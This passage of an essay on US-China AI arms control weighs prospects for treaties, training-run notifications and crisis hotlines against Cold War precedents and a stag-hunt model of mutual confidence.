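Some of these barriers are lower than Chatham House suggests. The United States has a reason to want an agreement because American law can't make a Chinese model safe, as Bessent's complaint about Chinese models in cyberattacks illustrates. Inspectors might not need to see the models, since a power meter can detect training without access to the code. The Commerce Department's suspension of Fable 5 showed that a government can stop a company it doesn't fully understand.

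The more hopeful reading is that arms control usually starts with channels and notifications. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the September agreements on working-level contacts and military crisis communications as an effort to make stability outlast the two leaders' friendship. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which quoted him, also reported that the summit had made no major breakthroughs. Scher and colleagues' plan for a treaty starts in much the same way, but adds a warning before each large training run, which would be a good test of the hopeful reading. Such a warning would require little of either side, but unlike anything agreed so far, it would show each how fast the other was moving.

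The Cold War offers some support for both readings. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them the year before, and in 1972 they agreed on the first limits on long-range missiles. In 2026 the two governments set up a channel after only the summer's hacking incidents and some alarming speeches, which is mildly encouraging. It does not contradict Chatham House, though, because neither government gave up anything to get it.

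Waiting for a crisis would be a poor plan even if Chatham House is right. A frightening accident would make mutual racing look worse. In the earlier stag hunt, that could lower the confidence Washington needs in China's restraint from 67 per cent to 50. But if Washington blamed Beijing for the accident, the confidence it actually has might fall from 60 per cent to 40, and it would keep racing. A government that has had an accident may also lie about it, as the Soviet government did about the anthrax at Sverdlovsk.

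Even if the talks lead to limits on AI, those limits could take years. Trump and Xi expect to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be their fourth meeting of 2026, an unusually high number. But if they took as long to get from a hotline to their first limits as Washington and Moscow did, those limits would arrive in 2035.
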